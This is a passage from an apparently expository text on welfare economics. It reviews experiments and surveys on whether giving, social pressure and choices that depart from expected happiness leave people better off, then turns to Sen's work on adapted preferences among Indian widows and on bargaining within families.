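To find out whether giving leaves someone better off, we need evidence besides the fact that she gave. Some experimenters ask people how they feel after giving, and others observe how far people will go to avoid being asked for money. Deciding can itself make people feel guilty or proud, so Bernheim and colleagues also compared how people felt when they divided money themselves with how they felt when a computer divided it for them.

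### Money divided by a person or by a computer

In 2021, 2,800 people completed an experiment on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant made seven choices about dividing money with a randomly assigned partner, who would learn what she had picked and what she had turned down. In the first choice, she could take $2 and give her partner $0.50, or take $4 and leave the partner with nothing. The later choices made sharing more attractive, first by raising the partner's share to $2 and then by lowering what she could get by not sharing from $4 to $2.50. The proportion who chose the more equal option rose from 32% in the first choice to 83% in the last.

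A computer also assigned her each of these allocations, and the partner then learned that she wasn't responsible. After every decision, whether hers or the computer's, she rated her guilt, pride, satisfaction with the money, sense of fairness, sense of unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction on a five-point scale. When she had made the choice herself, she also rated how she would have felt about the other option.

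The economists then used participants' choices to estimate how much each feeling matters. They gave every option a score, v, equal to a weighted sum of its seven ratings, and looked for the weights that best predicted what people chose. They modeled the choices with the exponential formula from reward learning, using v as the reward. To convert v into dollars, they measured how much it rose with each extra dollar the computer assigned to a participant whose partner got nothing.

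Suppose Norma shares to avoid guilt. Each rating runs from 0 to 1, satisfaction with the money has a weight of 3 and guilt a weight of −2, and an extra dollar from the computer adds 0.5 to v. Norma would rate her satisfaction with the whole sum at 0.9 however she got it. She would rate her guilt at 0.6 if she took the money herself and at 0.1 if the computer gave it to her.

Norma keeps everything: (3 × 0.9) − (2 × 0.6) = 1.5

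The computer gives her everything: (3 × 0.9) − (2 × 0.1) = 2.5

The difference is 1, so having the whole sum is worth $2 more to her when the computer decides.

The real participants resembled Norma to some extent. When the alternative was an even split of $2 each, choosing to keep $4 was worth only $2.31 to the average participant, while choosing the even split was worth $4.34. By definition, $4 from the computer, with nothing for the partner, is worth $4 on this scale. On average, an unequal allocation was worth $1.03 more to participants when the computer chose it than when they chose it themselves. A more equal allocation was also worth $0.37 more when the computer chose it, which is surprising if people share mainly because it makes them proud.

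One likely reason is that a person who shares knows how much money she has turned down. In the main version of the experiment, participants saw the computer's allocation without any alternative. When other participants could also see what the computer had rejected, the extra value of a more equal allocation fell to $0.17, too little to distinguish from zero, while the extra value of an unequal allocation was still $0.76.

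These results matter to a government that uses people's sharing decisions to set how much to redistribute on their behalf. Averaged over the seven choices, people's decisions overstated the net benefit to them of the more equal option by $0.80. (This figure covers both options for everyone, so it differs from $1.03 minus $0.37, which cover only the options people chose.) If a woman's choices suggest that sharing is 50 cents better for her than keeping everything, the average correction implies that she would be 30 cents worse off if somebody else imposed the same division. Her partner would still benefit from the money, but the $0.80 doesn't include the partner's welfare.

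### Weighing feelings by what people choose

The method depends on several assumptions about the ratings. People might adjust their ratings to justify what they have just done, so the economists asked a separate group of 200 to rate the options before choosing, and the results hardly changed. Careless ratings could distort the estimated weight of each feeling, but a statistical correction for this made little difference. A formula based on the seven ratings should underpredict sharing if they missed some feeling that makes people share, but it didn't. The method also assumes that the ratings vary enough from one choice to another to estimate the weights, and that people don't bias their ratings differently when they choose than when the computer does.

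The weights must also be the same in every situation. Weights estimated from a version of the game with an exit option predicted people's choices in the ordinary version well. But when the computer decides, people make no choices that could confirm they still weigh guilt against money in the same way.

The assumption that people ultimately care only about their own mental states doesn't hold for someone like Ruth, who gives from duty. Suppose she splits $4 evenly in this experiment, although she would have been happier with all of it and wouldn't have felt guilty. The formula's weights are fitted so that the chosen option gets the higher score as often as possible. If Ruth is unusual, her choice is therefore counted as random error. If many people are like Ruth and all rate the $4 option as unfair, unfairness will get more weight.

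The participants did seem to care about unfairness. Moving an option's unfairness rating from the bottom of the scale to the top made people about 10 percentage points less likely to choose it, with happiness, satisfaction and the other ratings held constant. Some of them probably found unfairness unpleasant. Others may only have meant that the division was unfair, and for them the method counts a moral judgement as a loss of welfare. Bernheim and colleagues can therefore measure how much better or worse an allocation is for someone who didn't choose it, but they assume that people who share generally do better by sharing.

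### Saving a life or receiving €100

Measuring happiness separately from choices can show whether people who choose to give end up less happy. Falk and Graeber (2020), in *Delayed negative effects of prosocial spending on happiness*, gave each participant either €100 or the chance to save a life. In the second case, the experimenters donated €350 to an organisation in India, enough for five tuberculosis treatments, which on average save one person. The study had 297 participants, according to *Prosoziales Verhalten macht auf Dauer nicht glücklicher* (2020), a press release from briq, the institute that Falk headed.

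Participants chose between two lotteries. One gave a 60% chance of the donation and a 40% chance of the money, and the other reversed these chances. The choice showed which outcome each person wanted, but the lottery determined which one she got.

The luck matters because generous people may differ from others in ways that affect their happiness. Suppose generous people are one point happier than others on a ten-point scale, and the donation makes no difference to anyone's happiness. If everyone got what they chose, the donors would be a point happier than the rest, and giving would appear to be the cause. Now suppose 100 generous people choose the lottery that favours the donation. About 60 of them will save a life and 40 will get the money, and only chance separates the two groups. They will be equally happy on average, which correctly shows that the donation had no effect.

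Falk and Graeber asked people how happy they were just before the experiment, just after it and four weeks later. Just after it, those whose lottery produced a donation were somewhat happier than those who got the money, though the evidence for this was weak. Four weeks later, the donors were significantly less happy than those who got the money. This was true even of people who had chosen the lottery that favoured the donation. Falk and Graeber suggest that giving brings a quick emotional reward and a better opinion of oneself, but that these fade, while people go on missing what they could have bought with €100.

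People who tried to save a life were happier a month later if they had failed and got the money. If welfare is happiness, the donation they chose was worse for them than the money. But they wouldn't necessarily have been happier if they had chosen the other lottery, because someone who picks the donation and gets €100 has the money and also knows that she tried to save a life. Suppose that a month later this knowledge adds 2 to her happiness and the money adds 1. She is then at 2 if the donation goes through and 3 if she gets the money. The experiment compares these two outcomes, so the donation appears to make her less happy by 1. If she had chosen the lottery that favoured the money, and got it, she would be at only 1. A person deciding whether to give or keep €100 would need to compare this 1 with the 2 from donating.

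### Spending a few dollars on someone else

Before Falk and Graeber's experiment, the best-known evidence suggested the opposite, that spending money on other people makes the giver happier. In 2008, the psychologists Dunn, Aknin and Norton gave 46 people $5 or $20 and told them to spend it that day, either on themselves or on somebody else. Those who spent it on somebody else reported being happier, but the sample was small and the result only just reached statistical significance.

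In *Does spending money on others promote happiness?* (2020), Aknin and her colleagues repeated the work with much larger samples and registered their plans in advance. *Prosocial spending encourages happiness* (Kim, Adams and colleagues, 2022) describes the three studies. In one, 730 people spent $2.50 on a goody bag, either for themselves or for a sick child at a local hospital. The givers were happier, and the evidence was statistically strong. Neither better presents nor a grateful recipient could explain the result, because the bags contained the same things and the givers never met the children. In the other two studies, people only recalled spending money on themselves or on someone else. One found no significant effect, and the other, with 5,199 people, found a small one. An atlas of replications, FORRT's *Spending Money on Others Promotes Happiness*, classes the outcome as mixed,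 while Aknin and her colleagues concluded that the effect is real but its size depends on the method.

Kim and colleagues stayed closer to the 2008 experiment. They gave 133 students at Berkeley $10 each in the morning and told them to buy a gift by five o'clock, for themselves or for someone else. The students mostly bought small things such as coffee and cookies. That evening they filled in the questionnaire from the 2008 experiment, which asks about ten positive emotions and overall happiness that day. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. But when asked how happy they had been immediately after spending the money, those who had bought something for another person gave higher ratings.

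The students may therefore have enjoyed giving without being noticeably happier by the evening. This would fit Falk and Graeber's finding that the benefit was brief, though their study covered a month instead of an afternoon and involved saving a stranger's life, a much larger act than giving a friend a box of cookies.

The two kinds of experiment also differ in what people gave up by giving. In the Berkeley study, everyone had to spend $10 on a gift before the end of the afternoon. Those who bought one for somebody else gave up a coffee and a pastry, and they couldn't have saved the money or paid a bill with it. Falk and Graeber's winners could do whatever they liked with €100, and a month later they may still have been enjoying it. The Berkeley students also gave because an experimenter told them to. Their happiness is evidence about the pleasure of buying a present, but it's hard to infer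 how someone feels after deciding to give away her own savings.

### A request at the door

Outside the laboratory, people often give because somebody asks them to. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent fundraisers to 7,668 households in towns around Chicago to collect for either a well-known local children's hospital or an unfamiliar charity in another state. Some households got no warning, while others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. Some flyers also had a box that households could tick to ask the fundraiser not to disturb them.

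The plain flyer reduced the number of households that opened the door by 9%, and the flyer with the box reduced it by 23%. If people enjoy giving, a warning should make them more likely to be in. The plain flyer had no clear effect on the number of gifts. When people could tick the box, giving to the hospital fell by 28% and giving to the other charity by 40%. Almost all of this drop was in gifts of $10 or less. People who wanted to help but disliked talking to strangers could have posted a cheque or given online, but only one household did.

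To measure the pressure in dollars, the economists had to know how much money it takes to get people to come to the door. They sent other visitors to ask 11,900 households to complete a survey, and varied its length and the payment ($0, $5 or $10). From the two sets of visits, they estimated that refusing the hospital in person lowered someone's welfare as much as losing about $3.75 would, and refusing the other charity as much as losing about $1.44.

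In their model, a person's welfare depends on the money she keeps, the satisfaction she gets from giving, and the pressure, which is greatest if she gives nothing and falls steadily as her gift grows. Suppose Lena gets 70 cents' worth of satisfaction from each dollar she gives to the hospital, and that the pressure disappears once she gives $10. If nobody came, she would keep her money, because giving away a dollar would cost her more than the satisfaction is worth. Once the fundraiser is at the door, she has these options:

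- give nothing: −3.75
- give $10: −10 + 7 = −3

She is better off giving $10 than refusing, so an economist is right to treat her gift as the best of her options once someone is at the door. But she is $3 worse off than if nobody had come.

DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that about half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the fundraiser. Averaged over all the households they approached, including those that didn't open the door, a visit for the hospital reduced welfare by $1.10 and raised $0.24 after costs, so each dollar raised would have to do about $4.60 of good to make up for the loss. Visits for the other charity reduced welfare by $0.44 per household and raised nothing after costs.

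### Paying to avoid a request

These estimates rely on what people do to avoid a fundraiser. In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) put Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main entrances of a supermarket near Boston. When a bell ringer at one door said "please give today", nearly a third of the shoppers who would have used that door walked about 70 feet further to go in or out another way. Andreoni and colleagues point out that the extra walk gives only a lower bound on how bad being asked would be for these shoppers, so it could be much worse for them than the walk.

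The economists also doubt that the request itself makes the shopper worse off. On their account, it arouses her sympathy, and she then gives and feels good or refuses and feels guilty. A shopper who knows this about herself may avoid the bell ringer as a dieter avoids chocolate cake. She would enjoy giving if asked, but doesn't think she can afford to give every time. In an earlier laboratory study by two of the economists, people who gave after a short written conversation with the recipient were happy to have done so. If people avoid fundraisers to limit their giving, the loss comes from giving more than they had planned, and an estimate of social pressure may measure the wrong thing.

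A different criticism applies even if pressure is the right explanation. In DellaVigna and colleagues' model, a person who doesn't answer the door feels no pressure, whether she is out or is avoiding the fundraiser. Bernheim and colleagues doubt this, because people can feel guilty about choosing to avoid a fundraiser. In 2025, they asked 496 people to imagine a fundraiser for a children's hospital calling at their door. Those inclined to give expected to feel much guiltier if they saw who it was and didn't answer than if they were out at the time.

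In their main experiment, Bernheim and colleagues tested the same idea with money. Some participants could take $3 to $5 and leave instead of dividing money with a partner, who would never know. Many took $3 to leave, although they could have stayed and kept at least $3.50. In one game, people could split $4 evenly or keep it all. The usual method, which finds the payment that makes people equally willing to stay or leave, gave a value of $4.11 for this game. But when people had to play, their reported feelings implied that the game was worth $5.01 to them.

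The two figures differ because offering people a way out changes how they feel. Leaving makes them feel guilty, so a payment to leave is worth less to them than the same money from the computer, and fewer people accept it. But the chance to leave also makes staying less pleasant, perhaps because people who stay know what they have turned down. The second effect was larger in this game and in one of the other two, so the standard method made the chance to share look worse for people than it was. The third game showed no clear difference. If fundraisers' visits are similar, the $3.75 figure may be too high. But people may feel guiltier ignoring a knock at the door than clicking a button to leave an online game, in which case the figure could be too low.

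### Giving in public

Charities and employers can also pressure people by publishing how much each person gives. In *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2019) put a money value on how people felt about public recognition for exercise and charitable behaviour. Recognition made people do more in all their experiments, but it left those who did little significantly worse off and those who did a lot significantly better off.

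A successful scheme can therefore leave the people in it worse off on average. Suppose a firm publishes what its ten employees give to a food bank. Three generous employees each get £10 worth of pride, and the other seven each suffer £6 worth of shame, so the ten employees lose £12 overall. Tom, who gives only when his colleagues can see him, might be in either group. He may be proud to see his name on the list, or he may give just enough to stay off the bottom of it and wish the firm did not publish it.

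Bernheim and colleagues worry about studies that infer the value of recognition from whether people choose to receive it. An employee who feels accountable to her coworkers might agree to have her name on the list because refusing would look bad, so her agreement would be a poor sign that she is glad the list exists.

### Commitment and larger sacrifices

Lena gives at the door because refusing would feel worse. The money goes to a good cause, but she gives to spare herself discomfort rather than on principle. Ruth would give to the famine charity even if nobody asked her and nobody found out. She might tick the box on the flyer, because she has already decided where her money should go and doesn't want to discuss it on the doorstep. DellaVigna and colleagues acknowledge that households which gave their fundraisers nothing, or gave only under pressure, probably gave to other charities for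 other reasons. Their estimate of the cost of pressure is therefore little help in judging how Ruth fares when she makes her usual donation.

Small sums also make it easy for feelings to outweigh money. Averaged over all participants, including those who chose to share, the bad feelings that went with keeping $4 instead of splitting it evenly cancelled out $1.69 of the money. The woman who took the hospital job gave up £15,000 a year. She may get more satisfaction from her decision than anyone gets from sharing $4, but it would have to last and be thousands of times greater to make up for the lost pay. Falk and Graeber's experiment used €100, a larger sum than in most such studies, and the good feeling lasted less than a month.

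Their result shows a sacrifice only if happiness is what makes a life go well. Bernheim and colleagues found that guilt, unfairness and satisfaction with the money still helped to predict people's choices after controlling for happiness and overall satisfaction. They conclude that happiness leaves out some of what matters to people's welfare. On that view, a donor who is less happy after a month might still be better off if the donation spared her enough guilt. Many desire theorists would add that her desire for a stranger to live was satisfied. Overvold wouldn't count that desire, because the stranger could have lived even if the donor had never existed. Sen could explain the same findings by saying that people sometimes choose what is worse for them.

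A participant's ratings could help show which of these explanations fits her. Suppose she shares $4 every time, but reports that she would feel no guilt about keeping it, takes no pride in sharing it, and is less satisfied when she shares. She looks much more like Ruth than like Norma, and an economist who averages her ratings with everyone else's won't notice her. But a few ratings on a five-point scale are weak evidence that she acts on a principle, especially when following it costs her only $2.

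## Surveys that compare choices with expected wellbeing

Experiments on giving mostly involve small sums, because few researchers can afford to offer people amounts like £15,000. A survey can describe a choice of any size and ask people both which option they would choose and which would make them happier. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 people in the United States these questions in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*. The respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults surveyed by telephone, and 633 students at Cornell University.

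The economists were testing whether people choose whatever they expect to make them happiest. Many economists use happiness surveys to measure how far people get what they prefer, which makes sense only if people do choose this way.

### When the two answers differ

One scenario offered two jobs that differed only in pay and hours. The first paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night. The second paid $140,000, but its unusual hours left about six for sleep. Respondents said which job would make them happier and which they would choose. Among the Denver patients who answered both questions, 87% named the same job both times. Another 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money, and 1% did the reverse. In the national sample, these last two groups were 7% and 1%.

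Across all the scenarios and samples, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. The students' answers differed more often, as these examples show (they leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way):

| Option A | Option B | Chose A, happier with B | Chose B, happier with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boring internship that helps your career | Interesting internship that doesn't | 35% | 3% |
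| $140,000 and less sleep | $80,000 and more sleep | 23% | 1% |
| Highly selective, isolated college | Less selective college with a social scene | 22% | 3% |
| Friend's birthday dinner | Favourite musician's concert | 15% | 7% |
| Saving a $500 air fare | Family gathering at Thanksgiving | 12% | 5% |
| Free apple | Free orange | 2% | 3% |

The economists included the fruit as a check on their method, because people rarely have any reason to pick an apple other than expecting to enjoy it more. In most of the other cases where choices differ from expected wellbeing, people choose money or a career. Someone who accepts a dull internship to get a better job later isn't acting from commitment in Sen's sense, so she has little in common with the woman who refused to work for a tobacco firm.

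The birthday dinner is a closer match to commitment, because Benjamin and colleagues told the students that they had promised a close friend they would come. About one in seven would keep the promise despite expecting to be happier at the concert. But some people would neglect a duty even when they expected to be happier fulfilling it. The Denver patients imagined driving to a concert and seeing a truck hit a parked car and leave. Calling the police might mean missing the whole show. Twelve percent would drive on although they expected to be happier if they called, compared with 7% who would call although they expected to be happier at the concert.

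These percentages depend on what the scenarios offer, so they don't estimate how often people give up happiness in real life. Some patients chose between two styles of painting, one that would bring $40,000 a year and fame after death, and another that would bring more money but no fame. Each patient saw the question with three different salaries for the second style. At any one salary, about 12% made a choice that conflicted with their expected wellbeing, but among those who responded consistently to higher pay, 22% did so for at least one salary.

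### Whether the gap is only measurement error

People misread questions and circle the wrong answer, which could make their choices and their expected happiness differ even if they always choose what they think will make them happiest. Imagine 100 such people, of whom 70 favour sleep and 30 favour money, and suppose that each has a 10% chance of slipping on each question. The number who appear to choose money while expecting to be happier with sleep is:

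(70 × 0.9 × 0.1) + (30 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 9.

The number who appear to do the opposite is also 9, so equally frequent slips on both questions can't explain a split of 12% to 1%.

A fixed difference in how often people slip on the two questions can't explain all the gaps between their choices and their expected happiness. Random answers pull the shares towards the middle, so the answers to the less reliable question should always be closer to 50–50. In Denver, 70% expected to be happier in the job with more sleep and 59% chose it, so the choices were closer to an even split. But when patients compared the two artistic careers, 38% expected to be happier with posthumous fame and 26% chose it, so the answers about happiness were closer.

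Benjamin and colleagues also tested whether seeing two similar questions made people look for a contrast and answer them differently. The share of people choosing an option differed from the share expecting to be happier with it by an average of 7.4 percentage points when separate groups answered the two questions, and by 10.8 points when the same people answered both. Asking the same people both questions may therefore account for some of the gap, but most of it remained with separate groups.

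Weakness of will is another possible explanation, so the economists asked many participants which option they would *want* themselves to choose. In 28% of cases their answer differed from what they thought they would choose, but the main results held when the economists excluded these cases. Only 7% of the students said afterwards that any conflict between their choices and their expected happiness had been a mistake, though 23% thought they would regret it.

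### What else predicts people's choices

The students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life, including their health, social status, family's happiness and sense of purpose. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor, explaining 38% of the variation in choices within each scenario. The other 11 aspects together explained 21% without it. Adding them to happiness raised the share explained to 41%, so happiness wasn't the only thing that mattered.

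With the other aspects held fixed, a one-point rise in an option's rating for the student's own happiness, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a 0.46-point rise in willingness to choose it, on a six-point scale. The corresponding rises were 0.12 for sense of purpose, 0.08 for family happiness, 0.08 for control over one's life and 0.06 for social status.

The figure for family happiness is especially relevant to the difference between sympathy and commitment. If a student enjoys seeing her parents happy, her own expected happiness should already include that enjoyment. The calculation holds her own happiness fixed, so the 0.08 suggests that she would give some weight to her parents' happiness even if it did nothing for hers.

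Students may rate their own happiness imprecisely, in which case the family rating could pick up some of the pleasure that their own-happiness rating missed. To test for this, the economists surveyed 230 of the students again, weeks or months later, to measure how much their answers fluctuated. They then added random error to the data, tracked how the results changed, and worked backwards to estimate the results with no error. The figure for own happiness rose to 0.59, but those for purpose and family happiness also rose, to 0.13 and 0.11. If the family rating had mattered only because it picked up the student's own pleasure, the correction should have reduced the figure for family happiness.

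Other aspects mattered most in the kinds of decisions students had described as important in their lives. In the internship scenario, adding them raised the share of variation explained from 24% to 37%. The figure for family happiness was 0.21, not far below the 0.27 for the student's own happiness. Perhaps some students were thinking of parents who wanted them to get a good job.

### Giving up welfare, or wanting more than happiness

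The student who keeps her promise may think the concert would be better for her but go to the dinner anyway, knowingly giving up some of her own welfare. Or she may think being a loyal friend is part of a good life for her, so that she gains by going even though she will be less happy. The survey recorded the same two answers in either case.

Benjamin and colleagues don't take sides. They point out that psychologists, unlike many economists, often equate welfare with the happiness people experience. On that view, choosing the less happy option may be a mistake. The students' explanations fit more than one account. Many said they weighed their own happiness against that of family and friends, and many said they put long-term goals, such as a career, ahead of short-lived happiness.

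Patients' answers to different wellbeing questions give some support to the idea that people's welfare includes more than happiness. When the Denver patients said which option would make them more *satisfied with life*, their answers conflicted with their choices 11% of the time, compared with 17% for each of two questions about happiness. According to *Life satisfaction and sustainability*, people who rate their satisfaction take everything into account in the right proportions. If so, some of the conflict between choices and expected happiness appeared only because the word "happier" left out things that were good for the patients. But a patient might also have judged which option would be more satisfying by asking herself which she would choose, and that would reduce the conflict whether or not the choice was good for her.

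A third question would help separate the two explanations: "Leaving aside your duties and what happens to other people, which option would be better for *you*?" A student who chooses the dinner but answers "the concert" expects to make a sacrifice. One who answers "the dinner" thinks the dinner is better for her, even if it is less fun. The woman who refused the tobacco job could answer the same question about her two offers.

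Some people would probably take "better for you" to mean "happier", and others to mean "what you'd rather have". Researchers could check which meaning a participant has in mind by describing Overvold's father, who dies so that his sons can go to college. A participant who says that dying was better for *him* is probably reporting what the father preferred. Even clear answers would show only what people believe about their own good, so a hedonist could still say that the loyal student is wrong about hers. But such answers would show how often people expect to be worse off, which neither of the original questions measures.

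### Weighting many aspects of wellbeing

If people care about more than happiness, a survey might try to measure everything they care about. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014) compiled 136 aspects of wellbeing from philosophy, psychology and economics. More than 4,600 Americans chose between hypothetical options for their next four years that differed in a few of these aspects. For example, one option might make a respondent's health "somewhat higher" and the other might make her social status "much higher". The economists used the choices to estimate a weight for each aspect.

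In personal decisions, the wellbeing of one's family ranked first, their happiness second, health third, and being a good, moral person and living by one's values fourth, with a weight of 0.40. Life satisfaction ranked eleventh. When people voted on imaginary national policies, they also gave high weights to freedom from corruption, to society helping those who struggle, and to other people's morality.

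Benjamin and colleagues propose that governments multiply changes in each aspect by its weight and add the results to track a person's wellbeing. Suppose a woman leaves the tobacco firm for a hospital. Her rating for being a good, moral person goes up by one unit, her freedom from stress goes down by one unit, and nothing else changes. Freedom from stress has a weight of 0.25, so the change in her index is:

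0.40 − 0.25 = +0.15.

The index rises, but we should conclude that her welfare has risen only if we already accept that acting morally makes her life go better for her. The method treats whatever people choose as part of their wellbeing, so it can't test whether they sometimes choose against their own wellbeing. Adding up a whole family's indices would also double-count the children's happiness.

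*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) used finer measurements. It collected over a million choices about 126 aspects of life from 3,358 people on Mechanical Turk, and based its main estimates on the 896 who answered questions about every aspect. A participant first rated her current life on each aspect from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes, such as four more points of one aspect and five of another. If she prefers two extra points of health to six of fun, a point of health must be worth more than three times as much to her as a point of fun.

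Family, financial security and health again had the highest weights. Parents gave a point of their children's health about 67 times the weight of a point of the average aspect, while life satisfaction had only about twice the average weight. "You doing your duty" ranked 103rd and "You feeling generous" 107th.

The surveys used different wordings, scales and samples, which may explain why duty ranks low although morality ranked high in 2014. The weights also measure only how much people want a small increase. A woman who rates herself at 95 for doing her duty may not care much about reaching 96, yet refuse any salary that would require her to drop to 20. The weights are therefore a poor guide to the large sacrifices and absolute principles that matter most in arguments about commitment.

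### Hypothetical choices and the wish to look good

Keeping an imaginary promise requires no sacrifice, and people may like to think of themselves as loyal. In the 2014 survey, power over other people, social status and a high relative income ranked lowest. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that participants were reporting the preferences they would like to have. They add that such preferences may be a better guide to welfare than those behind actual behaviour. But such answers are a serious problem for measuring how often people act on principle, because people who only admire principled behaviour would appear principled themselves.

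The wish to look good less plausibly explains why people choose money over happiness. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues observed in *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (2010), an earlier version of the 2012 study, that social or moral pressure would probably have pushed people towards the lower income. Such pressure is more likely to have inflated the number who said they would go to the birthday dinner.

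For the 2025 survey, participants judged whether someone would play down how much they wanted each aspect because wanting it might look bad. These judgements explained about 15% of the variation in the weights, and correcting for them left the ranking mostly unchanged. However, the question was about wants that people hide, such as earning more than the neighbours, so it is less suited to detecting people who exaggerate how much they care about doing the right thing.

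There is some evidence that hypothetical choices can be informative. Benjamin and colleagues cite experiments in which people overstated their willingness to buy a product. In one of these, with beef steaks, people nevertheless valued an improvement in quality about equally whether or not they had to pay. It is hard to know whether this also applies to promises and careers, where people may not foresee how they will feel when they have to choose. In the 2012 study, respondents also had to predict their happiness, and some of the students who chose the selective college might have been happy there.

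The 2025 paper recommends looking for real situations in which people face the same trade-offs. For instance, researchers could approach people who are deciding between two job offers and ask each person which job would make her happier and which would be better for her. They could then see which job she takes and how she is doing a year later.

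## Self-sacrifice shaped by deprivation and social role

Asking people how well off they are works only if they notice when they are badly off and are willing to say so. Amartya Sen found reason to doubt this in a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, a year after famine had struck Bengal. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum recounts Sen's observation that nearly half of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of the widows, none of whom chose "indifferent".

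Indian widows tend to be especially deprived of food and health care, so one would expect them to report more illness than widowers. In *Widowhood and its Associated Vulnerabilities in India*, Hossain (2024) reports that both men and women can go short of food or suffer abuse after losing a spouse, but women are more vulnerable. Sen concluded that the widows had quietly accepted their deprivation, and that an economist who measured welfare by people's dissatisfaction would mistake this acceptance for good health.

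### Whether deprived people under-report illness

Some of the gap may have come from the widowers. Nussbaum remarks that people who are used to being looked after may be unusually discontented when the person who did it has gone. Some of the widowers in Singur may also have been ill and reported it accurately. *Widowhood status, morbidity and mortality in India* (2023) analysed 82,607 adults aged 25 and over from a survey that interviewed Indian households in 2004–05 and again in 2011–12. Among those who reported an illness, a higher proportion of widowed than of married people died in every socio-economic group.

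Sen found a similar pattern across Indian states. Kerala has the highest literacy and the longest life expectancy, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, which has poor schools and clinics, has one of the lowest rates. Americans report even more illness than Keralans. Sen argues that people with more education and better health services are better at recognising when they are ill.

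Comparisons between individuals count against a simple version of this idea. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, analysed a 2014 national survey and found that poorer people reported worse health. They also describe a 2009 study by Subramanian and colleagues, in which the odds of reporting an illness in the past 15 days were about 2.5 times as high for people with no education as for people with post-secondary education.

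But deprived people can report more illness than others and still leave much of it unreported. Suppose 40 of every 100 people without schooling are ill and 20 say so, while 12 of every 100 graduates are ill and 10 say so. The people without schooling report twice as many cases as the graduates (20 to 10) but leave ten times as many unreported (20 to 2). Subramanian's result rules out under-reporting large enough to reverse the difference between the groups, but it doesn't measure how much under-reporting there is.

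A follow-up survey years later would be a better test. If widows often fail to notice or mention illness, then widows who said they were well should die sooner than married women of the same age and income who said the same. Even this wouldn't show whether the widow or a relative had made the mistake, because Indian surveys often let one member of a household answer for another, and a widow's brother-in-law, for example, may not know that her chest hurts.

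More objective questions only partly solve the problem. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that India's early national surveys counted people as ill if they had spent at least 24 hours in bed or couldn't carry on their normal activities, while later surveys counted any departure from a person's usual wellbeing. The earlier definition depends less on feelings, but a woman who has to cook for eight people even with a fever will carry on her normal activities and count as healthy.

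### Bargaining within a family

A person's willingness to accept a small share of the family's food or money also affects how much she gets. Economists have often avoided this subject by treating a family as one person, or by assuming that an altruistic head divides everything up. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, started instead from bargaining theory. A husband and wife may both gain by living together, but they can divide the gain in many ways, and once none of it is wasted, a division that is better for one is worse for the other. The mathematician John Nash proposed the division that maximises the product of the two people's gains, measured from what each would have without an agreement.

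Suppose a couple have 100 rupees a day to spend on their own needs. If they separated, she would have 20 and he would have 40. If she gets x, his gain is (100 − x) − 40, or 60 − x, so Nash's rule maximises

(x − 20) × (60 − x).

She gets x = 40 and he gets 60. If she found a job that would give her 40 on her own, they would get 50 each under the rule. A woman with little to fall back on therefore gets less, even if she knows exactly what she wants.

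Nash assumed that both people see their own interests clearly. Sen thought this was often untrue of families. He cites observers who say that a typical rural Indian woman would find a question about her personal welfare unintelligible, or would answer it by describing her family's. Suppose the wife is partly like this. When she judges what is good for her, she gives a weight of three quarters to her own share and one quarter to her husband's. A share of x then looks to her like

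0.75x + 0.25(100 − x) = 25 + 0.5x,

and separating looks like (0.75 × 20) + (0.25 × 40) = 25. She sees herself as gaining 0.5x from the marriage. If we apply Nash's rule to the gains as the couple see them, it maximises 0.5x × (60 − x), which gives her only 30. If she gave the two shares equal weight, every division would look the same to her and the rule would give her nothing.

Sen didn't commit to this formula or any other. He claimed only that, other things being equal, a person who values her own wellbeing less will get less of it from the bargain. She will also accept the result. An economist who looked only at her consent would conclude that she wants less than other women, and one who added up the couple's preferences might give her own welfare almost no weight. She may be quite happy with 30 rupees because she likes to see her husband eat well, but that pleasure doesn't replace the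 lentils or medicine the other 10 might have bought her.

Some writers infer from answers like these that the idea of personal welfare doesn't apply in such societies. Sen replies that a woman can be undernourished whether or not she has ever thought about her own interests. People's ideas about their interests also change, sometimes quickly, when they take up politics or paid work. A family can more easily keep giving women less when they don't distinguish their own good from everyone else's. Sen writes that "the underdog comes to accept the legitimacy of the unequal order", so a lack of protest is poor evidence of equality.

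Family members' beliefs about each other's contributions also matter. Women who cook and look after children make it possible for men to earn, but the earner tends to get the credit. Sen quotes Zarina Bhatty's 1980 study of women in Allahabad who made beedis, a kind of cheap cigarette. Most of them had more money to spend and more say in spending it, and most said their families treated them better because of what they earned. By contrast, Maria Mies found that the lace makers of Narsapur gained little pay or standing from their work. Their lace sold on the world market, but they made it at home, in what everyone called their spare time, and they regarded it as a supplement to their husbands' work.

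International figures from 1980 fit Sen's account only loosely. In Africa outside the north, women's rate of economic activity was 65% of men's, and their life expectancy was 7% higher. In southern Asia, women's activity rate was 34% of men's, and their life expectancy was about 1% lower. But in northern Africa, where women's activity rate was only 16% of men's, their life expectancy was still 5% higher. Sen accepted that five regions were too few for a firm conclusion. The studies of beedi workers and lace makers are more informative about how earning changes a woman's position, though they rely partly on the women's own accounts.

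### What is wrong with an adapted preference

Everyone adjusts to circumstances, so it isn't obvious when an adjusted preference stops being a good guide to welfare. The social theorist Jon Elster based his account of adaptive preferences on the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. In his sense, a preference is adaptive if the person has lost her desire for something she can't have, through a process she neither controls nor notices. This excludes the preferences of people who deliberately train themselves to want less or who change their minds because they have learned something. Elster adds that if someone is free to do something and free not to do it, necessity can't have shaped her wish to do it.

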